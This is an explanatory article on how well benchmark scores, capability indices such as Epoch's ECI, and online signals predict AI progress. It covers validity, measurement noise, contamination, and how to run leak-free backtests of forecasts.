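# Do Benchmark Scores and Online Discussion Predict AI Progress?

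## What public signals stand in for, and what it means for them to predict

Forecasting progress in artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what AI systems will be able to do in the future and how that will affect work, science or security. Nobody can measure most of those things directly, so forecasters usually start from a *proxy*, a public signal they can measure instead. The best-known proxies are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The *target outcome* is the later event or quantity the forecaster wants to predict. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) made a similar distinction between indicators and targets in *Forecasting AI Progress*, when they asked a panel of experts what the field should study. The problems the panel ranked near the top included how good the available performance metrics are and how to validate forecasts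 whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

### A coding score and a claim about programming

In late 2024 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a forecast of this kind in a podcast interview. His signal was SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark of programming tasks. Each task is built from an issue (a bug report or request) filed on GitHub, a site that hosts open-source code, and since resolved by a human programmer. The model receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests, some of which fail on the old code, then check that the issue is resolved and that nothing else has broken. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

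In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei says the best score rose from 3% to 50% in ten months. He expects it to reach about 90% after another year, though he adds that he doesn't know. He also suspects that a score of 90 or 95%, if nobody has gamed the benchmark, would mean models could autonomously do "a significant fraction of software engineering tasks".

That forecast has two links. One runs from today's score to a later score, and the other from the later score to the work.

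The score kept rising, but some months behind his extrapolation. In February 2026, about fifteen months after the interview, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a best result of 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Anthropic later reported 93.9% for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the timing had been exactly right, the claim about software engineering would have been as open as before, because comparing scores does not involve observing anyone's work.

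Suppose today's score correlates at 0.95 with next year's score, and next year's score correlates at 0.3 with some measure of automated work. If today's score has no other connection with that work, and the relations are linear, the correlation between today's score and the work is the product of the two, about 0.29. Better evidence that today's score predicts next year's would not change the 0.3 correlation between next year's score and the work.

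METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, examined part of the link between benchmark scores and real work (METR, 2026). It used SWE-bench Verified, the vetted subset of 500 tasks to which the later scores above refer. Four maintainers of three software projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written changes, without knowing whether a human or a model had written them, and decided whether they would merge each one. After adjusting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, METR found that the merge rate was on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests. METR warns against reading this as a ceiling on ability, since each model had one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. Writing a change that maintainers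 would merge is also less than automating engineering.

In a few cases the signal is so close to the target that the difference hardly matters. In their 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they correctly forecast that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. The signal was close to the target because a chess rating summarizes games won and lost, and they were forecasting success at winning games.

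People discussing AI's effect on programming have struggled to stick to one prediction target. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that programmers would still have to specify the design and the conditions. The same week, Preston Fore's *Fortune* article *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) presented this as a warning about developers' jobs. Amodei later complained to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that people had misread him. He listed a series of separate outcomes, the first and last of which he called "worlds apart": models write 90% of the lines, then all of them; models do 90% of the whole job, including testing and writing memos, then all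 of it; and, much further along, companies need 90% fewer engineers.

Even the first outcome on his list, the share of code written by AI, is hard to measure and is itself another proxy. About seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that models wrote roughly 50% of the lines that Anthropic merged, and perhaps closer to 90% counting single-use scripts. It also argued that nobody knows how to convert a share of lines into a gain in engineers' speed.

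### The main signals

Forecasters draw on a fairly small stock of public signals.

| Signal | What it counts | Who produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Single benchmark (SWE-bench Verified) | Share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes | Academics, companies and non-profits write the tasks; AI developers and outside testers run them |
| Capability index (Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI) | One number per model, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks | Epoch AI, a research organisation; the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes an index of its own |
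| Preference leaderboard (LMArena) | Votes by people who compare two models' answers, converted into a rating | The site's operators, from visitors' votes |
| Time horizon | Length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% | METR |
| Search volume (Google Trends) | Searches for a term as a share of all searches, rescaled from 0 to 100 | Google, from its users' searches |
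| Forum posts | Posts, comments or votes on a subject | Users of Reddit, Hacker News and similar sites; researchers do the counting |
| Repository stars | Accounts that have bookmarked a software project | GitHub users |

Searches, posts and stars are measures of what people do, so they reflect what models can do less directly than test scores. A surge of searches for a model's name may follow a better model, an advertising campaign or a scandal.

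What a signal measures can change while its name stays the same or nearly the same. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, Artificial Analysis recently replaced one coding benchmark in its index, SWE-Bench Pro, with another, DeepSWE. The series of SWE-bench scores has a similar break. When OpenAI introduced the Verified subset in August 2024, its model GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set with the best open-source harness (the software and settings used to run a model), compared with 16% of the original set. Amodei's 3% dates from the beginning of 2024, before Verified existed. If his 50% is a Verified score, as seems likely, part of the rise he described came from the change of test.

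### Predictive, construct and external validity

Psychologists have long had a vocabulary for asking what a test score is good for, and researchers who evaluate AI have borrowed it.

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a signal recorded now agrees with an outcome recorded later. It depends on the outcome as well as the signal. For example, a SWE-bench score might have high predictive validity for next year's SWE-bench score and almost none for next year's hiring. A fair test needs outcomes that weren't used to make the forecast, and a simple baseline forecast that it should outperform.

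*Construct validity* concerns whether a test measures what its makers claim. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, reduce the matter to a line of logic:

M(F) ∧ A → I

Benchmark scores alone don't support inferences about what a model can do; they do so only together with further assumptions. Even the modest inference that a model will do about as well on new tasks of the same kind requires three: the test tasks are independent of the model, so it was not trained on them; they are independent random draws from one population of tasks; and there are enough of them. Extending the inference to software engineering requires a fourth assumption, that the tasks represent that kind of work.

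For SWE-bench Verified, this last assumption is shaky. Epoch AI points out that the selection favours clearly written issues with an unambiguous solution, and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the fixes in under an hour. The annotations OpenAI released put only 45 of the 500 tasks above an hour. A model could score 91% without completing any of the longer tasks, so 90% is an odd threshold for autonomous engineering. A similar complaint applies to professional exams. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

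Benchmark makers often don't establish what their benchmarks measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which used a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition at all. Only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity, a figure that *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites.

Researchers can look for such evidence in the scores themselves. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does so for 56 benchmarks and 53 models, using two checks from the social sciences. Tests of the same concept should agree with one another (convergent validity), and tests of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity). The paper acknowledges that the first check is limited because a new benchmark can only be compared with older ones, which may themselves be invalid. On discriminant validity,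 *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes a study in which several widely used safety benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. A better safety score on one of those may mean little more than that the model is more capable.

*External validity* is whether a finding holds for other models, people or dates. METR's maintainers covered three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified and 95 of its 500 tasks, and the newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap between test score and merge rate appeared in all three projects. The merge rate was also rising more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year, but this held in only two of the projects. When METR kept only models that had led the field on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls the evidence for the slower rise weak. The gap is better supported, but applying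 it to the models of late 2026 requires assuming that it persists, which this study did not test.

A test may forecast an outcome well even if it measures something other than its name suggests, for instance because both the score and the outcome rise over time. *One Capability or Many?* reports that a structural test, which checked whether the economic benchmarks form a block of their own, and a predictive test gave conflicting results on the same data.

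### Noise and bias

Scores contain random error. For a model whose true success rate is 80%, the standard error on 500 independent tasks is about 1.8 percentage points, not counting variation in how the testers ran it. Outcomes are noisy too. When METR gave its maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw 34% becomes 50%. Without that correction, the average gap between test scores and merge rates would be 34.9 points instead of 24.2.

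Random error makes a signal look less closely tied to an outcome than it is. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out by how much in 1904. Call the *reliability* of a measurement the share of its variance that comes from real differences between the things measured. Then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the signal × reliability of the outcome)

A correlation is the covariance of two quantities divided by the product of their standard deviations. Independent random errors add nothing to the covariance on average, but they increase both standard deviations, so the correlation shrinks. With a true correlation of 0.8, a signal of reliability 0.7 and an outcome of reliability 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.8 × √0.63, or about 0.635. A reader who squares that number would conclude that the signal accounts for 40% of the variation in the outcome, when the underlying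 quantity accounts for 64%.

Averaging repeated runs makes a score more reliable. With four runs whose errors are independent, reliability rises from 0.7 to 0.90, and the observed correlation rises from 0.635 to about 0.72. A researcher can also correct the correlation for noise mathematically, given good estimates of the two reliabilities, but these are often missing. *One Capability or Many?* cites figures in which only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. The corrected correlation also describes the underlying quantities, so the observed correlation of 0.635 is still the relevant one for a forecaster who has only the noisy score.

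Bias is error in a consistent direction. We can write a measured score as T + b + e, where T is the true value, b the bias and e the random error. Averaging over n independent runs shrinks the typical size of the random error by a factor of √n but leaves the bias unchanged. A bias that is the same for every model doesn't affect correlations, but it distorts any forecast that depends on a fixed level, such as 90%. A bias that grows from one generation of models to the next is worse, because it looks like progress on a chart.

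SWE-bench Verified appears to have two biases that pull in opposite directions. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, had at least six engineers examine each one, and found material faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests call a function by a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix that uses another name fails every time. METR examined failed changes across 27 issues and found that the tests had rejected a valid change in only one. Both findings can be true, because faulty tests also reject bad changes and OpenAI had selected the tasks most likely to have faults.

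The upward bias comes from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) over up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or word-for-word details of the problem. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, and stopped reporting scores on it.

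Both biases can affect scores near the top of the scale. If OpenAI's audit is right, about 82 of the 500 tasks are faulty, and a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%. Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% then implies that it passed around fifty tasks with material faults. It may have inferred what the hidden tests required, or it may have seen the answers in training. Rerunning the same 500 tasks, however many times, would not show which.

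## How a signal is tested on data it has not seen

Nearly any trend line fits the data used to draw it. An *out-of-sample test* compares the line with outcomes that were not used to draw it. The cleanest way to do this is to publish a forecast and wait, but that can take years, so researchers often run a *backtest* instead. They pick a past date, make a forecast using only what was available then, and score it against what followed.

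### The procedure

Suppose someone wants to test whether Epoch's capability index, the ECI, predicts its own later values. The steps are these:

1. Choose the target outcome, the horizon and the error measure. The target might be the highest ECI score of any released model, the horizon twelve months, and the error the gap in index points.
2. Set the *forecast origin*, the date after which no information may enter the forecast.
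3. Obtain the *data vintage* of that date, meaning the dataset as it stood then, before later corrections.
4. Fit the forecasting method to those data, including choices such as how many years of history to use.
5. Write down the forecast, ideally with a range.
6. Score it, and score some baseline forecasts on the same outcome. Common ones are "no change" and "same trend".
7. Move the origin forward, say by three months, and start again from step 3.

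Choosing the forecast horizon before seeing any results stops a forecaster from picking the one at which a method happens to do well. A forecast of "no change" is nearly right for most signals over two weeks but rarely over two years, so this baseline is harder to beat at short horizons.

Step 3 is often the hardest, because many databases overwrite their old values. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from finance. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many data services no longer hold the original figures. A backtest of a stock-picking rule on those years may therefore use numbers that no investor had at the time.

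### Error measures and baselines

For a forecast of a quantity, the usual measure is the *root mean squared error* (RMSE). With n forecasts f and outcomes y:

RMSE = √( Σ(f − y)² / n )

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is in the same units as the target. It gives large errors extra weight because it squares each error before averaging. For example, errors of 1 and 7 points have an average size of 4 points but an RMSE of 5.

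For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster gives a probability p, and the outcome y is 1 or 0. The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 regardless of the outcomes. Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by stating the probability they believe. Scoring them only on how often they were on the right side of 50% doesn't give them that incentive.

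Neither number means much alone. An RMSE of 5 ECI points would be good over three years and dreadful over three weeks. The *skill score* sets the error against a baseline's:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast ÷ error of the baseline)

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, one as accurate as the baseline has a skill of 0, and a less accurate one has a negative skill. The value also depends on the error measure, so a forecast with half the baseline's RMSE has a skill of 0.5 if skill is calculated from RMSE, but 0.75 if it is calculated from mean squared error.

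Averaging scores over different kinds of questions can hide which kind a forecaster is good at. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions, half of them coin flips and half about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who has no insight into the rare events but improves their score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.1, which is better because lower scores are better. A benchmark that ranks forecasters by average Brier score would therefore favour the one who can't predict the rare events. Separate skill scores for the two groups would show the difference.

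The choice of baseline can also determine whether a forecast appears skillful. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave language models with search tools 287 questions about what would happen after 1 July 2026. The best model's squared error was about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast, a skill of 0.31. For 54 of the questions, there was also a price on Polymarket, a prediction market where traders bet on events. With that price as the baseline, the best three models had only a small positive skill.

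### How Epoch builds its index

An exam board that wants to compare students who sat different papers has to estimate how hard each paper was. The statistical method for this is item response theory, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies it to models and benchmarks. Each model m has a capability C. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. An S-shaped curve joins them:

expected score of m on b = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

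A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models far below that point all score near zero and models far above it all score near 100%, so the benchmark separates only the models in between. A steeper slope makes that middle range narrower. Epoch gives WeirdML and ARC-AGI the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model's expected score rises from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML, but over only about 13 on ARC-AGI. A jump in a model's ARC-AGI score may therefore look like a large gain in ability when its ECI has risen fairly little.

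Epoch estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together from the scores, because neither is known in advance. This is possible because the tests have models in common. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, Epoch can compare A with C through B. The scale is arbitrary, since adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

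*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the published research behind the index, uses 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It fits the curves by least squares, on its own scale, where GPT-5 scores about 2.65. Epoch's current version uses a Bayesian fit, which also gives a range of plausible values for each model. Neither version uses release dates or training compute, so nothing in the method forces scores to rise over time.

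Both assume that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is plainly untrue. Claude models do better on SWE-bench Verified than their capability score implies, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images.

The main difficulty with using a joint fit for forecasting is that past scores keep changing. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that new results can shift a model's score even when its own data have stayed the same. Grok 4 was ahead of OpenAI's o3 by 147.4 to 146.8 in Epoch AI's edition covering models up to December 2025, but behind it by 146.9 to 147.1 in the September 2026 table. When Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026, ProPakistani reported its score as 161. By September it had been revised to 162.5, a difference equal to roughly a month of progress at the recent pace.

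Some of these changes come from corrected tests. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, 43% of the problems in the easier tiers of the original FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, had errors, as did 40% of those in the hardest tier. Epoch now rescales the old scores to account for the errors. Other changes come from benchmarks that are too hard at first. Ho and colleagues think the index probably overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks, because almost all their early scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve.

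### Forecasting the index

In one backtest, Ho and colleagues drew a straight line through the record-setting models up to the start of September 2024 and extended it by a year. The line was slightly too low. They had deliberately chosen a cutoff that made prediction hard, just before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model.

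This is encouraging given the unfavourable date, but it is only one line from one forecast origin, and "slightly" describes the error without giving a skill score. They also appear to have fitted the line to capabilities estimated from the full dataset, including later models. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the estimated pace of progress over the whole period fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year, and the backtest undershot by more.

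A small example with four OpenAI models and two origins shows how much the date can matter. The first three models' scores come from Epoch's table of September 2026. Epoch later gave the fourth, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, a score of 167. At each origin, the forecaster draws a line through two models' scores and extends it to the release date of a third.

| | Origin: 9 April 2024 | Origin: 7 August 2025 |
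|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | GPT-4, March 2023: 126.2 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024: 127.6 |
| Latest model | GPT-4 Turbo: 127.6 | GPT-5: 150.0 |
| Slope, points a year | 1.3 | 16.9 |
| Forecast | 129.4 for 7 August 2025 | 168.1 for 3 September 2026 |
| Outcome | GPT-5: 150.0 | GPT-6 Astra: 167 |
| Error of the forecast | 20.6 | 1.1 |
| Error of "no change" | 22.4 | 17 |
| Skill against "no change" | about 0.1 | about 0.9 |

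The same method is almost no use in April 2024 but works very well in August 2025. GPT-4 is at 125.8 in another edition of Epoch's figures. Using that value raises the slope to 1.7 and the forecast to 129.8, but the skill still rounds to 0.1.

The failure comes from starting the line at GPT-4. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) notes that GPT-4 topped the index for about a year, so the line measures a lull. The slope also can't be estimated with any confidence, because the two models' scores differ by only 1.4 points and the 90% interval around GPT-4's score is 9.3 points wide.

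A longer history would have improved the forecast. Epoch AI later extended the index back to December 2021 and estimated a pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after. A line rising 8 points a year gives a forecast of 138 and a skill of about 0.5. However, Epoch calls the scores from before 2023 highly uncertain, and it estimated them partly from later data.

The example also isn't a true vintage test, because it uses a table that a forecaster at the time couldn't have had. Two models fix the table's scale, and one of them, GPT-5, came out sixteen months after the earlier forecast origin, April 2024.

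The endpoints were also easy to choose in hindsight, and they strongly affect the result. If the forecaster had waited until 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released o1 (142.7), and drawn the line from GPT-4 to o1, the forecast score on GPT-5's release date would have been 148.6, with a skill of about 0.8.

The combined skill for the two origins in the table depends on the error measure. It is about 0.27 with RMSE, because the one large miss dominates, and about 0.45 with the average absolute error. Someone who chose the measure after seeing the results could describe the method as mediocre or as fairly good.

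Epoch's own trend line is a somewhat better test. Epoch fitted it to 13 record-setting reasoning models, using data from 1 September 2026, two days before Astra's release. The line gives 165.3 for the release date, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8, which includes Astra's score of 167. The previous record was 162.5, so the skill against "no change" is about 0.6. The line's error was 1.7 points, compared with 1.1 for the two-point line, even though Epoch used far more data and forecast from a later date. The two-point line's success was therefore probably due in part to luck.

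Ho and colleagues used simulated data to examine whether a forecaster in 2024 could have noticed that the trend was changing. When the pace of progress doubled for all models and the noise was moderate, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when progress had not sped up, the method still reported a speedup in 38% of cases on average, and in 14 to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. On real data, it estimated that the pace rose by a factor of 1.95 in early 2024, just short of their threshold of two. They recommend treating a reported speedup as a reason to investigate further.

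### What to hold out

Forecasting forwards in time is only one way of keeping data back, and the way researchers split the data determines what they can conclude.

The least demanding split holds out individual scores. Ho and colleagues did this with ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the scores into ten parts, fitted the curves to nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. Their R² was about 0.86. On held-out data, R² is a skill score that compares the squared errors with those from always predicting the average outcome. An R² of 0.86 shows that the S-curves fill gaps in a table of scores well. It is only weak evidence about forecasting, because the fit can use the same model's results on other tests and the results of models released later.

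Holding out every score after a chosen date leaves only the data a forecaster would have had at that time. Backtests on agent benchmarks do this when they fit to older models and predict newer ones. The method tests whether a relation found in earlier data still holds later.

Holding out a whole family of models, such as every Claude model, tests whether a relation found among some developers' models applies to another's. Models in a family tend to share training data and methods, so fitting on one Claude model and testing on a closely related one may make the prediction look better than it would for a developer whose models were not in the fit. Such a split would expose patterns like Claude's strengths on SWE-bench Verified.

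Holding out a whole benchmark tests whether the index carries information about tasks not used to build it. Ho and colleagues ran a related check, dropping random sets of benchmarks 100 times and refitting each time. The median pace of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as with the full set, and 95% of the values lay between 0.43 and 0.64. So the trend doesn't depend on a handful of benchmarks, but this check doesn't show whether it predicts scores on the omitted ones.

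They also compared their scores with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. They fitted a line to a random 60% of the models and used it to predict the other 40%, with an R² of 0.85. A single benchmark, GPQA Diamond, had an R² of 0.75 on the same kind of test. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so guessing the average time horizon would have been more accurate. Because the split was random, later models could help predict earlier ones, so the result is better evidence for converting one measure into the other than for forecasting either.

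A forecast about a future model from a new developer on a new kind of task involves all three changes at once. A signal that predicts well on each split separately may still predict poorly on the combination.

### Few independent outcomes

Even a well-designed backtest of AI progress has little data to use, because the period from March 2023 to September 2026 contains only three full, non-overlapping twelve-month periods. A method with no real advantage, which beats its baseline half the time by luck, has a one-in-eight chance of beating it in all three.

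Moving the origin forward a month at a time gives many more forecasts, but they overlap. If one new training method lifts every model in 2025, every forecast from 2024 misses in the same direction. When each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the average of n errors is as uncertain as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two.

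Yes-or-no questions have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues note that many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on the 2024 presidential election. A forecaster who treated one candidate's victory as certain and answered the other questions accordingly had about an even chance of an excellent score. Among many competitors, the winner is likely to be someone who made a risky bet like this and got lucky. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods and changing the date from which forecasts are made, so that each big event affects only one period. By that standard, the 287 questions that Wang and colleagues posed on a single date amount to fewer than 287 independent tests.

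### How backtests leak

A backtest leaks when information from after the forecast origin gets into the forecast. Trend-line forecasts usually leak through revised data and choices made in hindsight. Researchers increasingly use language models as forecasters because a model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, but leaks are harder to control with them.

Information about an outcome can leak into a backtest through the model's own memory. Developers publish a training cutoff date to warn users about stale answers, and it doesn't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked about a 2023 meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, its answer was that there was no public record of one. When the prompt stated that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date,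 15 November. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove a leak, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October.

Search engines can also leak later information, even when results are limited by date, because web pages can change while keeping their original publication date. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo, limiting the results to January to September 2024. One page, dated 14 January, highlighted the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. The ranking of results can leak information too, even if every page is old. A search for "wuhan" limited to the period before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology, which few people outside the field had heard of before the pandemic.

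Choosing questions because their answers are already known can also reveal those answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer could be known in 2025 only if she had died before then. For questions about AI milestones, the revealed answer is often yes. "Will a model do this before 2030?" can have a settled answer in 2026 only if a model has already done it, or if models have somehow become unable to. In two published sets of forecasting questions, Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% and 10% of the questions revealed their answers in this way.

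Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. On one such set, even weak classifiers reached over 80% accuracy by exploiting shortcuts in the questions.

Finally, a researcher may try many methods and report only one. If 20 worthless methods each have a 5% chance of appearing to beat the baseline, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one appears to beat it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because a researcher who chooses a start year, a set of benchmarks and a definition of "frontier model" after seeing the results has in effect tried several methods. Ho and colleagues recognised this risk in their decision to start in 2023 and also published the results with the older data included.

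### Remedies and their costs

A registered plan addresses selective reporting. Before running the test, the researcher publishes the target, the horizon, the error measure, the baselines and the fitting rule, and afterward reports every result. This leaves less room to adapt when circumstances change, and AI benchmarks saturate or disappear within a few years. The plan therefore has to specify what happens if the chosen signal stops existing and, for an index like the ECI, which edition will be used to judge the result. A plan also does not correct for information that a language model has already absorbed.

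Pinned data, meaning dated copies that nobody can alter, solve the problem of revisions. This requires saving each edition of a capability index as it appears, or a large part of the public record for a language-model forecaster. Wang and colleagues assembled about 20.1 million news pages captured before 1 July 2026, together with old versions of 684 Wikipedia articles. The archive contains no information about later events, but it is limited to what the crawler collected. It helped less with questions about technology, health and culture, where the useful evidence was often on company or regulators' websites.

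They therefore added live web search and used a language model to check whether each page was public before the origin. They gave the checker neither the question nor the answer, so it couldn't favour evidence that pointed towards the outcome. It withheld 16% of 302,561 pages. They had 3,087 pages checked again with more effort, and the second check found later information in 14 pages that had passed the first. These figures are reassuring, but the comparison wouldn't reveal a mistake that the checker makes at both levels of effort.

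Wang and colleagues wrote their questions using fixed rules where they could. One question asked whether the first estimate of British growth in the second quarter of 2026 would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. The threshold came from data available before the origin, so knowledge of the outcome couldn't influence it. They acknowledge writing some other questions with the outcomes visible. Paleka and colleagues suggest keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been verified by the time of the test. This removes questions like the one about the Queen, but also many long-range questions, which are often the ones people want to ask about AI.

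To limit leaks from memory, a researcher can use only questions about events that happened after the model's release, or at least a few months after its stated training cutoff. There are fewer such events for newer models.

Live questions avoid these leaks because the outcome doesn't exist yet. But results arrive weeks or months later, often after developers have replaced the model that made the forecast. Scores from different periods are also hard to compare because the questions differ. Forecasts of AI capabilities several years ahead take even longer to score. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to about 4.4 units on their scale by October 2028, and nobody can score that forecast for another two years.

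## Backtests: predicting newer models from older ones

Researchers use backtests either to predict how well models will score before anyone has built them, or to predict how an existing model will do on one test from its results on others. The second is easier, and papers on the "predictability" of AI often attempt that one.

### From training compute to scores

Early studies started from training compute, the amount of arithmetic a developer spends on training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers choose it in advance, so a reliable link from compute to scores would let them forecast a model before training it. David Owen, in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), used an S-curve for this:

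score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b·log C)))

C is the training compute, and a and b come from fitting the curve to existing models. Owen pooled public models from different developers, although some developers get more out of the same compute than others. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen found that compute predicted the average score over BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, but not the scores on individual tasks. One possible explanation is that scores on individual tasks jump suddenly, but at different levels of compute, so the average rises smoothly.

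Ho and colleagues cite another of Owen's findings, that forecasting is especially hard before scores reach the steep part of the curve. Suppose a model scores 1% and a model with twice the compute scores 2%. Extending the S-curve by five more doublings of compute gives a forecast of 41%. If the first model had scored 1.5% instead, a difference well within the noise of most benchmarks, the forecast would be 8%.

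### From a few benchmarks to the rest

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tried to get around differences between developers by replacing compute with a short summary of each model's benchmark scores. They collected results on eight common benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families, such as Meta's Llama 2, which comes in three sizes. Base models have not had the later training that turns them into assistants.

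They then ran a principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models, then the one that explains the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%.

Three equations connect compute, benchmarks and the score they want to predict:

B ≈ γ · S

S ≈ θ·log C + ν

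Y ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(−(β · S + α)))

B is a model's result on one of the common benchmarks, S is its capability vector (the three components), C is its training compute and Y is its score on some other task. Each benchmark has its own γ, and each model family has its own θ and ν, because families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. The last equation is the same for every family. To predict Y for an existing model, a researcher can calculate S from its benchmark results and put it into the last equation, without using C.

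For multiplication of two-digit numbers, Ruan and colleagues published the fitted formula in terms of the original benchmarks:

log-odds = 1.62 MMLU + 1.95 ARC-C + 0.55 HellaSwag − 0.63 Winogrande + 0.14 TruthfulQA + 6.80 XWinograd + 6.52 HumanEval − 8.00

The scores of Meta's Llama 2 7B give log-odds of −0.27, or a predicted accuracy of 43%, and those of the larger Llama 2 70B give 2.01, or 88%. XWinograd, a multilingual language test with no obvious connection to multiplication, has the largest weight. Presumably the models that did well on XWinograd also did well on multiplication, but this may not hold for later models.

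The 80% figure doesn't show that the first component can separate two models of similar strength. The largest known training run in the sample used almost 50,000 times as much compute as the smallest, and over such a range nearly every score rises together. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that principal component analysis summarises the data but isn't a model that the data could refute. Latent factors do form a testable model, and the paper proposes comparing them with components by how well each predicts a subtask left out of the fit.

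Ruan and colleagues tested their method by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the scores of stronger ones. For most tasks, they fitted it to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B and held out the other 30. On tasks where earlier researchers had reported sudden jumps in ability, the components predicted the held-out scores much better than compute did. For tests of agents (models that take a series of actions with tools), they held out only the top scorers, which were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 alone on the other. The method predicted these agent scores accurately, but for very few models.

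This holdout splits models by compute rather than release date. Gemma 2B, from 2024, fell below the compute limit, so it helped fit the curves that were then used to predict larger models, including BLOOM, from 2022. The test therefore shows that a relation found among small models extends to large ones, but a forecaster also needs it to hold when training methods change. The test also left some room for hindsight, since Ruan and colleagues used three components partly because three gave the best predictions in most of their experiments.

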